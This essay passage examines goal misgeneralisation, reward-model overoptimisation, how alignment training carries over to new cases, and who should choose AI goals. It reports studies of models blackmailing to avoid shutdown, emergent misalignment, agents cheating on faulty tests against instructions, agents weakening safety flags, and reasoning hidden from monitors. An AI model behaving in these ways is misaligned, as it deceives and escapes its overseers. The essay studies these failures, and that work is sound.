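The same is true of Bhatia's puzzle. A short program could replay the model's moves and reject the illegal one, however confident the model was. Programmers can also run a new compiler on thousands of existing programs, although passing those tests doesn't prove it will compile the next program correctly. Many important outputs have no tests like these. A hospital may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right, and the design Howard wanted for an original project could look fine until somebody had spent a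 year building it. For these, a reviewer needs another way to tell which answers to doubt.

### Predicting success one question at a time

People's sense of how hard a question is was a poor guide to how reliably earlier models would answer it. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing tasks. They rated each question by how hard people would expect it to be.

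Accuracy fell as the questions got harder, but the models also made mistakes on the easiest ones. Models that could add numbers with dozens of digits sometimes failed on a request such as "Add 3913 and 92". GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Older models had often avoided answering, while the newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and people checking the answers frequently missed errors on difficult questions. These models are long out of date, but the study shows why a user can't assume that a model that does hard things will also do easy ones.

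*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single scale of difficulty used in earlier work with 18 scales, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model follows written rules to rate each question on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. Researchers then run the model they want to assess on 16,108 rated questions. Its ability on a scale is the level at which it has an even chance of success.

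One of their examples is a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, which has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires levels of only 2 and 1 in those abilities, and the model gets 90.5% of that set right. Questions in the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, often require levels of 4 or 5, and it gets 13.3% of those right. Both sets test mathematical reasoning, so someone who saw only one score would badly misjudge how the model does on the other set.

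Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give detailed results for predictions about single questions in a preprint with the same title. To predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, they trained a random forest on the ratings and on how easy each answer is to guess. They measured the chance that this predictor ranks a random question the model got right above a random question it got wrong, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones, the figure was 0.84 for questions like those used to train the predictor, 0.81 for new kinds of task and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks.

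So the predictor also does worse on questions unlike those it was trained on, although it held up better than two predictors that worked directly from the text of the questions. The researchers think it would improve if its training questions covered more combinations of demands and, especially, if more of them were very hard.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an undated summary, reports about 88% prediction accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This looks like a misreading of the preprint, which gives a ranking measure, not the percentage of predictions that are right. That measure is 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B on familiar kinds of question, and about 0.85 and 0.84 on new tasks.

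The predicted probabilities are also fairly accurate. They differed from the actual success rates by about one percentage point on average on familiar kinds of question, and by about four on new benchmarks. This accuracy is useful for planning reviews. Suppose a predictor gives 700 answers a 95% chance of being right and another 300 a 50% chance. If those chances are accurate, the first group contains about 35 errors and the second about 150, so reviewers who check only the 300 will see about four-fifths of the errors and know that about 35 remain in the answers they didn't check.

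This method still accounts for novelty. One of the 18 scales, atypicality, rates how unusual a question is, because a model may get a common question right simply by having trained on something similar. The other scales rate other demands, such as reasoning and knowledge. Bhatia's puzzle shows why leaving novelty out would be unwise. A board one move from solved requires almost no reasoning or knowledge, so a prediction based only on those demands would wrongly be that his model succeeds.

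The evidence for these scales comes from models answering questions that a computer can grade, without tools. An agent that spends a day on a software project makes thousands of choices, many of which depend on what happened earlier, so rating the original request may not help much in predicting where the agent will go wrong. Each new model must also answer the test questions before anyone can predict its errors. This takes modest resources for a developer, and a smaller version of the test reduces them by about two-thirds with slightly less precise results.

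## Learned goals in conditions they were not learned in

An agent can fail even when all its skills work. Suppose a delivery robot crosses the city without bumping into anyone but leaves the parcel at the wrong house. Unlike a robot that gets stuck on a kerb, it has every skill it needs but is heading for the wrong destination, so someone watching for clumsy or hesitant behaviour would see nothing to worry about.

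Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. It matters for the argument's fourth premise, about goals, because developers often don't write a system's goals down. They train the system and hope that it has learned the goal they had in mind, and that this goal will carry over to new conditions as well as its skills do.

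### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In their best-known experiment, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

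In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, so the rewards could not show which goal was correct. This is the same problem as with the sine curve and the polynomial, but with goals instead of curves. Going right was probably easier to learn.

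Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to separate this failure from a failure of skill, by testing whether an agent's movements look more like the pursuit of a goal or a fixed routine. In a small grid world, one simulated agent walked efficiently to the place where its goal used to be, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. The method gave a probability of 7% for another agent, which had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point changed. But an agent that reached the correct goal also scored 99.99%, so the researchers needed to know the real reward to tell it from the first agent. They also concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

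It may not make sense to ask which single goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent had two parts, a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead and an actor that chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, the actor kept moving right all 114 times it got there, past the spot the critic valued most. So the actor seems to have learned "move right" and the critic "get to the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin".

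In another game, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, and the training data is consistent with either.

### Would a detector have noticed?

The altered CoinRun levels contain the same coin, walls and enemies as the training levels, and only the coin's position is new. Langosco and colleagues did not test any novelty detectors, so we can only guess how one would have performed. A detector that worked from the picture might flag a coin with no wall beside it. But the critic's estimates hardly depended on the coin, so a detector that measured distance in the agent's learned representation might well miss the change, as with the leopard-print sofa.

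Every generated level is new in some way, so a detector sensitive to small differences in layout would also flag many levels that the agent handles correctly. Even after a correct warning, a person would still have to think to check which goal the agent was pursuing. Someone who watched it clear one obstacle after another could easily conclude that it was coping well.

### A few coins in odd places

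Langosco and colleagues reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. The agent then went for the coin far more often in the test, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level. An agent trained this way also went for coins anywhere else in the level.

That agent was extrapolating with respect to the coin's position, yet its goal still carried over. A coin in the middle of the level was outside the training range for both this agent and the original one, so the range cannot explain why only this agent went for it. The two agents differed in whether their training levels ever separated the coin from the end of the level.

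The amount of variation needed also depends on the game. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, the researchers gradually enlarged the corner region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Varied training levels help only if they separate the intended goal from whatever usually accompanies it. The original levels were already very diverse, but the coin was always at the end. Somebody had to realise that the coin's position mattered and change it. People have to do this work, but they do it when they design the training, long before there is an unfamiliar case to review.

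### Answers that nobody judged

In CoinRun, the reward was correct. For a language model, nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers often collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

The reward model is accurate mainly for the kinds of answer that people judged. Training favours whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly because the reward model is wrong about them. The developer's training can therefore cause a distribution shift, moving the answers away from the kinds people judged even if users keep asking the same questions.

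Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of answer length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers are always better among those that people judged, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length. Training then keeps making answers longer after the extra length has stopped helping.

Measuring this with people would have been expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

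They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the reward model's scores change the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved the answers, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

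best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they wear off. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Larger reward models had smaller β, so their gains lasted longer.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic. The slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is then zero at d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers. The gold score in the table is measured in standard deviations and starts at zero for the original model.

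| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The small reward model's own score keeps rising down the table, because choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set can't lower the top score. A developer who watched only that score would think the model was steadily improving. The curve for reinforcement learning also peaks, at d = e^(α/β − 1).

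The evidence for these curves is good within this artificial set-up. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. That paper measured real quality using GPT-4's preferences.

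A reward model's score can overstate an answer's quality even when the answer resembles the training data. Suppose the score is the answer's true quality plus random noise, both following bell curves, and the noise has half the variance of the quality. An answer that scores 3 points above average is then only 2 points better on average, because choosing high scores also favors answers whose noise happens to be positive. Under these assumptions, more selection would still always improve the answers, but by less than the scores imply. When more selection makes answers worse, something else must be the cause. Gao and colleagues expect that it is mainly answers moving outside the reward model's training distribution. That seems likely, though they offer it as an interpretation of their curves.

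### Nearly always right

A reward model can also do very well on test data and still be a terrible thing to optimise. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers, with true values between 0 and 1. A reward model scores 999 of them perfectly but gives the highest score to the remaining one, which is worthless. Its average error is only about 0.001, but a system that picks the top-scoring answer will always pick the worthless one.

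Regret is the gap between the true value a system achieves and the best it could have achieved. In this example, the error is almost zero and the regret is as large as it can be (assuming one of the other answers is worth 1). Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved a more general result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). For a given data distribution, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error threshold, there are realistic distributions on which a reward model can meet the threshold and still lead to high regret.

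The worthless answer can be within the range of the training data, as long as it is rare enough that its score has little effect on the average. Optimisation then makes it common. A test of whether an answer could have appeared in training would not flag it.

### When to stop, and when to ask again

The distance d only partly works as the boundary that a developer needs. Measuring it requires no new human judgements, and for a single method it closely tracks the rise and fall of the gold score. But the same d can mean different things for different methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get similar results. Gao and colleagues also point out that a small, well-aimed change could substantially alter a model's behaviour while hardly increasing d.

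Gao and colleagues needed the gold scores to find the peak, and in real use, getting those scores means asking people. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation turns harmful, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit how hard they optimise. The first claim is probably too strong for a developer who can keep testing, since Gao and colleagues could predict the peak scores for reward models of different sizes. But those predictions relied on a gold model that could judge any number of answers. A developer with an untried reward model and a small budget for human judges is closer to the situation Maier and colleagues describe.

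The developer can also collect new judgements as the answers change. Gao and colleagues work out what this should achieve if a developer covers the distance d in k equal steps and trains a new reward model before each one:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances can be added together. If so, two rounds double both the distance at which the score peaks and the height of the peak. The formula must fail for very large k, since asking more often can't improve a model without limit. It also doesn't give the number of judgements each round needs. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the earlier work found no explicit law for the amount of data.

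This is still a sensible use of people's time. The judges evaluate a sample of the model's current answers, so the reward model's training data change as the answers change. The judges don't have to work out which answers are unfamiliar.

### Training that spreads and training that doesn't

Developers also train language models to behave well in general, but the training cannot include every situation in which a model might behave badly. It has proved hard to predict how far the training carries over to other situations.

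A learned goal can carry over much too far. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave malicious advice. They called this emergent misalignment. The misalignment did not appear when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was the same in both cases, so the model must have learned something about the intention behind it.

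Good behaviour does not always carry over to new conditions so easily. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has evidence of his affair that it could use to blackmail him. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training, averaged over three such tests.

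| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI resists the temptation | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the test, because in them a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, while in the test the AI itself has to act. Training on advice still matched the best result from the similar dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and it did better on a broader audit. Ranking the training sets by their resemblance to the test would have put them in mostly the wrong order.

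The advice was also better written, so distance alone doesn't explain this. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this revision, misbehaviour went back up to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think the reasons in an answer teach a model more than the action does, which fits the result about insecure code.

Training directly on dilemmas similar to those in the test also made the test less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that was not trained on those dilemmas. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the problem was solved. Kutasov and colleagues say that even a score of zero for the later model doesn't guarantee safety in every situation,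 since their tests cover only some of the ways a model could go wrong.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had not used. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment in which training on traits such as truthfulness had improved behaviour broadly. The result held for one open model but was much weaker for others.

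Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less encouraging in December, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes, because Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the methods that had worked best. But developers can't assume that good behaviour will carry over to situations unlike the training, so they have to test for it there.

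Those tests may also get harder to interpret. People can learn what a model is aiming at by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Its written reasoning may therefore show less of what led to an action.

### A cheat in the shared record

A model's behaviour can change a great deal even when its task stays the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit an honest attempt anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

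Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could see a record of the code their teammates had submitted. Of these, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained a cheat marked as accepted. All the agents in these comparisons used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and had the same rule against cheating.

Models differed widely. One accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So only some models have this weakness, though it was common among those Vaid tested.

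The agents may have treated the accepted cheat as permission. When lone agents with an empty record were told in one sentence that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence. A cheat in the record also showed agents a method that worked, which would explain why many copied even cheats marked as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

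Cheating could carry over to a new problem that had an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect depended on the conversation. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated.

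Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates in real projects could be very different. But the results are a problem for any oversight rule based on novelty. A programming problem would get the same novelty score whether or not a teammate had cheated. And once most of a team is cheating, cheating is no longer unusual, so a reviewer who sees only unusual submissions could end up checking the honest work.

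Warnings worked better when they came early. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, while 82% cheated if the record had already marked it as accepted.

### Asking which goal was meant

Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has proposed concept extrapolation as a way to involve people before an agent acts on the wrong goal. He describes it in an AXRP podcast interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. The system looks for several interpretations of its goal that fit the training data equally well. When those interpretations lead to different actions, it can ask a person which is right.

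In Armstrong's example, an AI system earns rewards for producing pictures of happy people. In the training data, every smiling face has the word "happy" on it and every other face has "sad". The rewards don't show whether the face or the word matters, and at first this makes no difference. Once the system can change the words, it can write "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling.

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, worked on a version in which each smiling face had a red bar under it and each frowning face had a blue one. Colour is much easier to learn than expression, so an ordinary classifier would tend to rely on the bar. The company's method found both ways to sort the images, by expression and by colour. A person could then choose between them by saying whether a frowning face with a red bar belonged with the smiles.

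*CoinRun* (2023) applied the method to the coin problem. An ordinary agent did only 3.63% better than one that simply moved and jumped to the right, and that advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. With the new method, the agent found both "go right" and "get the coin", and one answer from a person was enough to choose between them. Its advantage over the simple agent was then more than four times as large.

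This is a better use of a person's time than reviewing every unfamiliar level. If the coin is at the right-hand end, both goals lead to the same place, so there is no need to ask anyone, however strange the level looks. The approach resembles the detectors that abstain when several models fit the training data but disagree about a new case, except that here the disagreement is about which goal to pursue.

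The method has serious limits, some of which Armstrong raises himself. The CoinRun agent kept learning, without rewards, on levels where the coin was in other places. It needed those levels to find out that the coin isn't always at the end of the level. In conditions that neither the agent nor its designers have met, there may be nothing to prompt the agent to ask.

There can also be too many readings. Armstrong imagines pictures that contain either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit also separates the zeros from the ones, so there are hundreds of features. Choosing among 1,000 readings could take as few as ten yes-or-no questions, if each answer ruled out half of the remaining readings. The greater danger is that the correct reading isn't on the list. The AI can then end up with the wrong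 goal even if a person answers every question honestly.

The interpretation that best fits the data may be the wrong one. If an AI system learns about happiness from videos, "make videos like these" will always fit at least as well as "make people happy". Armstrong believes a system with a good model of the world would find the intended interpretation fairly easily, but says he has not proved it. He also says it is easy to construct examples where the method fails because there are too many options and a wrong choice would do too much harm.

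Some concepts can reasonably be refined in more than one way. "Hot" once covered both how warm something feels and what a thermometer measures, and scientists later separated the two. The designers of a system that had learned to keep a room from getting too hot might never have considered which they meant. If the system prompted them to choose, they would have to decide then what they wanted.

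## Where people should keep control of goals

The argument's fourth premise is that setting goals lies outside a model's training data, so people have to do it. An example is the decision to control the room's temperature, which somebody made before anyone could ask what "too hot" meant. But "setting goals" covers several kinds of decision, and AI systems already make some of them.

### Four decisions in one project

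Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 research project in which Claude agents did nearly all the work. Their task was, roughly, to find out whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, just as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings.

Their score depended on two reference points. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did by itself, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. A method's score was the share of that gap it recovered:

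(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose the floor is 60% accuracy and the ceiling is 80%. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week, which would raise accuracy to 64.6%. The agents recovered 97%, which would raise it to 79.4%, but they had far more working time, 800 hours in total, and used about $18,000 of computing.

| Level | Decision in this project | Who made it |
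|---|---|---|
| Ultimate values | AI should stay under human supervision, and this is worth paying for | People, before the project began |
| Choice of problem | Study whether a weak model can supervise a strong one | People |
| Specification | Count success as the share of the gap recovered | People |
| Sub-goals | Which hypotheses to test, and with which experiments | The agents |

The agents scored 97%, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the score overstated their success if people wanted a method for supervising such models. Better experiments might not have helped, because the agents were already close to the maximum score. Somebody would have had to change what the score measured.

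Whether a task counts as a goal or a means depends on the level at which one considers it. Studying weak supervisors is a goal for the agents, but a means for a company that wants safe AI. Anthropic compares these levels to the stages of a career. A new employee is told to fix a button, a more experienced one is told to find out why a network is slow, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter.

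Low-level choices can still be dangerous. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A company could choose every project itself and still lose control through the steps its agents take.

### What OpenAI's researchers still chose

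OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) covers how much of the company's research its agents can do. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed, without anyone stepping in, an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

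OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so better delegation could explain part of the rise. The figures are also limited evidence about choosing goals, because a person had already decided that each task was worth doing and suitable for an agent. An agent that completed all of them might still be poor at choosing the next one.

A September report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), describes more directly which decisions people kept. They set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, but that is weak evidence about influence, since a decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence. People also guided work in progress. Over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour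 tasks needed at least one intervention.

AI is already starting to play a part in choosing research ideas. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

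These reports show who makes the choices at OpenAI, but they can't show who would choose better, because a company may keep a decision for its staff out of policy, habit or caution, regardless of what its agents could do.

### Is choosing a goal a prediction?

The fourth premise is hard to test when the AI is a language model. Its training data contain many examples of people setting goals, in grant applications, business plans and party manifestos. If those examples mean that goal-setting is inside the data, the premise is false. If every real decision counts as outside the data because its circumstances are new, the label is as uninformative as it was for long requests.

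Even if models do extrapolate badly, concluding that people should therefore choose the goals requires treating that choice as a prediction with a right answer. Part of choosing goals does involve such predictions. For example, a laboratory could ask its researchers and a model which of 100 proposed projects will produce a useful result, fund them all, and count the correct forecasts several years later.

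The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation doesn't apply to the choice of values. Two researchers might agree on every forecast, including each project's cost and chance of success, and still disagree about whether to spend the money on making AI safer or on fighting malaria. Further forecasts would not settle their disagreement. A model might accurately predict which option most people prefer, but somebody would still have to decide whether the majority's preference should settle the matter.

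For the parts that are prediction, the argument also holds only if people extrapolate better than models. Anthropic has some evidence on this from real work sessions in early 2026. Its researchers picked 129 moments at which a person had taken the investigation in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the person's was better. It favored the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases and the best model of April 2026 in 64%.

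This does not show that models have better research judgement than people. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose moments when the person had gone wrong. Another person seeing those moments for the first time might also have made a better choice. With 129 moments, each percentage could be off by eight or nine points by chance. The rise is more informative than either figure, since all the models faced the same moments and human choices.

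If the rise continues, weak extrapolation will stop being a reason for human control. Anthropic considers it possible that research taste, the sense of which problems matter and which results to trust, is "just another AI capability" that models lack at first and later acquire. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that can generate research questions itself, according to Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*. Someone who thinks people should choose goals only because models choose them badly would have to let such a system choose once it did so better than people.

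### Until somebody can check the choice

A good reply for defenders of the argument is that people should keep choosing goals until someone can verify that a model chooses them well, even if it already does. This reply doesn't require them to prove that people extrapolate better than the model.

Verifying a model's choices takes much longer for research directions than for individual experiments. Suppose a laboratory wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of a model's choices are seriously bad. Even if it never sees a bad one, it needs about 300 choices with known outcomes, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. Ten agents running hour-long experiments could reach that number in 30 hours. A laboratory that picks ten research directions a year would need 30 years, plus however long the last directions take to succeed or fail, and would have replaced the model many times by then.

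Distribution shift is a problem here too, because a good record is evidence about future choices only if they resemble past ones. A model that has picked 300 good experiments on small models has little record of deciding what a company should study.

Few people have such a record either. Laboratory directors choose research programmes after making only a handful of earlier decisions, some of which turned out badly. Defenders of human control can answer that human failings are familiar, and that many people with different views set the goals of different laboratories, while copies of one model might all make the same mistake. I find no evidence in either company's record that settles this, and the answer is weaker where a few executives make most of the decisions.

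In any case, the reply changes the argument by making human control depend on whether anyone can check a choice. A choice can be hard to check even when it closely resembles the training data.

### What each definition would have people do

The accounts of range in earlier sections lead to quite different jobs for people.

| Account | What people would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Review nearly every output if the data have many variables, or almost none if a few learned coordinates define the hull | Does little to separate right answers from wrong ones |
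| Distance in a learned representation | Build a monitor for each model, choose a threshold, and repeat this after retraining | Misses unfamiliar inputs that look familiar to the model |
| Distribution shift | Limit where the system operates, and test it on newly labelled cases from each new setting | Labels take experts' time and may arrive after the first errors |
| Detection | Handle the cases on which the model abstains, at a known cost in rejected cases | Guarantees need assumptions that may not hold |
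| Learned goals | Decide what the goal means when different readings lead to different actions | The intended reading may be missing |

People have a say over goals only in the last row. In the weak-supervision project, "raise the score" and "find a method that works on production-scale models" lead to the same experiments at first. They lead to different ones when a method raises the score but is unlikely to work at production scale, and that is a good time to ask a person, as in Armstrong's concept extrapolation. But the person would only be clarifying a goal that somebody had already chosen. None of the five accounts helps anyone decide whether the project is worth doing.

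### Who answers for the choice

Other reasons for human control don't depend on how well models generalise. Pope Leo XIV gave one in a speech to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*, quotes him as saying that the decisive question about AI is "What purpose should it serve?" and that people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject its applications". AFP's *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026) reports that he also warned against giving AI agents legal personhood or rights, and said their developers must clearly bear responsibility for what the agents do.

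The purpose of a powerful system affects many people who had no part in building it. On this view, those people are entitled to an explanation from whoever chose the purpose, and to some way of changing the choice or penalising a bad one. An AI system can't answer to them in this way, so a person or a human institution should choose it.

An election shows why accuracy isn't enough. Even if a model could predict every vote correctly, most people would still want to hold the election, because voting gives the winner authority and lets voters remove the winner later.

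One objection is that courts hold companies liable even though companies aren't human. A legislature could likewise require an AI system to carry insurance and pay for the harm it causes. That might compensate victims, but fining a company also gives its owners a reason to behave differently, because they lose money. It isn't clear who would have that reason if the AI system alone were liable. If its developer would, then people are still being held responsible.

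A more serious objection is that the argument doesn't justify leaving the choice of goals to the people who currently make it. The public has a much better claim to decide what powerful AI is for than the staff of one laboratory. OpenAI partly concedes this in its September report, where it makes decisions about whether and how to automate AI research depend on "informed democratic choices" as well as on human control. The Pope raised the same problem when he said the "most urgent" challenge was finding international institutions to put ethical principles into practice, according to the Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026).

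Accountability also doesn't require a person to make every decision. A minister answers for a department without reading each letter it sends. In the weak-supervision project, someone should be able to explain why Anthropic chose the problem and how it defined success, but the agents can pick the experiments.

### Steps that nobody can take back

Some mistakes are easy to reverse. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fraud, which banks often catch afterwards and correct at an acceptable cost by cancelling the transaction. In the weak-supervision project, a laboratory can abandon a bad experiment, but it can't recall a model's parameters once people have downloaded them.

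Suppose a step brings a benefit of 10 if its goal is right. If the goal is wrong and people can reverse the step, the loss is 5. If they can't, it is 100. With a chance p that the goal is wrong, the reversible step is worth taking on average when

10(1 − p) > 5p,

that is, when p is below 67%. For the irreversible step the limit is 9%. If a reviewer stops half of the wrong goals and none of the right ones, the limit for the irreversible step rises to 17%. Review makes more steps worth taking in this example, but only because the reviewer catches mistakes.

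A more reliable model also lowers p, so this reason for human control can weaken as models improve. It weakens slowly, because showing that p is very small takes a long track record, and people may have no record for a step nobody has taken before.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. A patient may die while a doctor considers the model's advice, and an attacker may exploit a software flaw while an engineer waits for permission to fix it. Slowing down also doesn't require a human decision, since a waiting period can be automatic. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to slow down and look for errors, but it supports human approval only where people are likely to find them.

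Some leaders want people to keep control of the most consequential decisions. The Pope said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on limits to AI's capabilities, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

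### A score for the experiments, but not for the score

It matters less who chose the steps when people can easily check the results, as with computer-checked proofs. The weak-supervision agents could try unpromising ideas at little risk, because a poor method would get a low score.

A check like this works only after someone has set a standard. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving. People could test the 97% score by trying the method on production-scale models. It may take years to learn whether studying weak supervisors was the right decision, and no experiment can confirm that AI ought to stay under human supervision. This is therefore a stronger reason for people to control values and the choice of problems than to control sub-goals.

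One weakness is that models now do much of the checking. Anthropic used a Claude model to judge whether Claude's coding sessions had succeeded. It also has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. These checks are useful, but if the model that does the work and the model that checks it judge success by the same wrong standard, people may not hear about the problem.

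### Approval in name only

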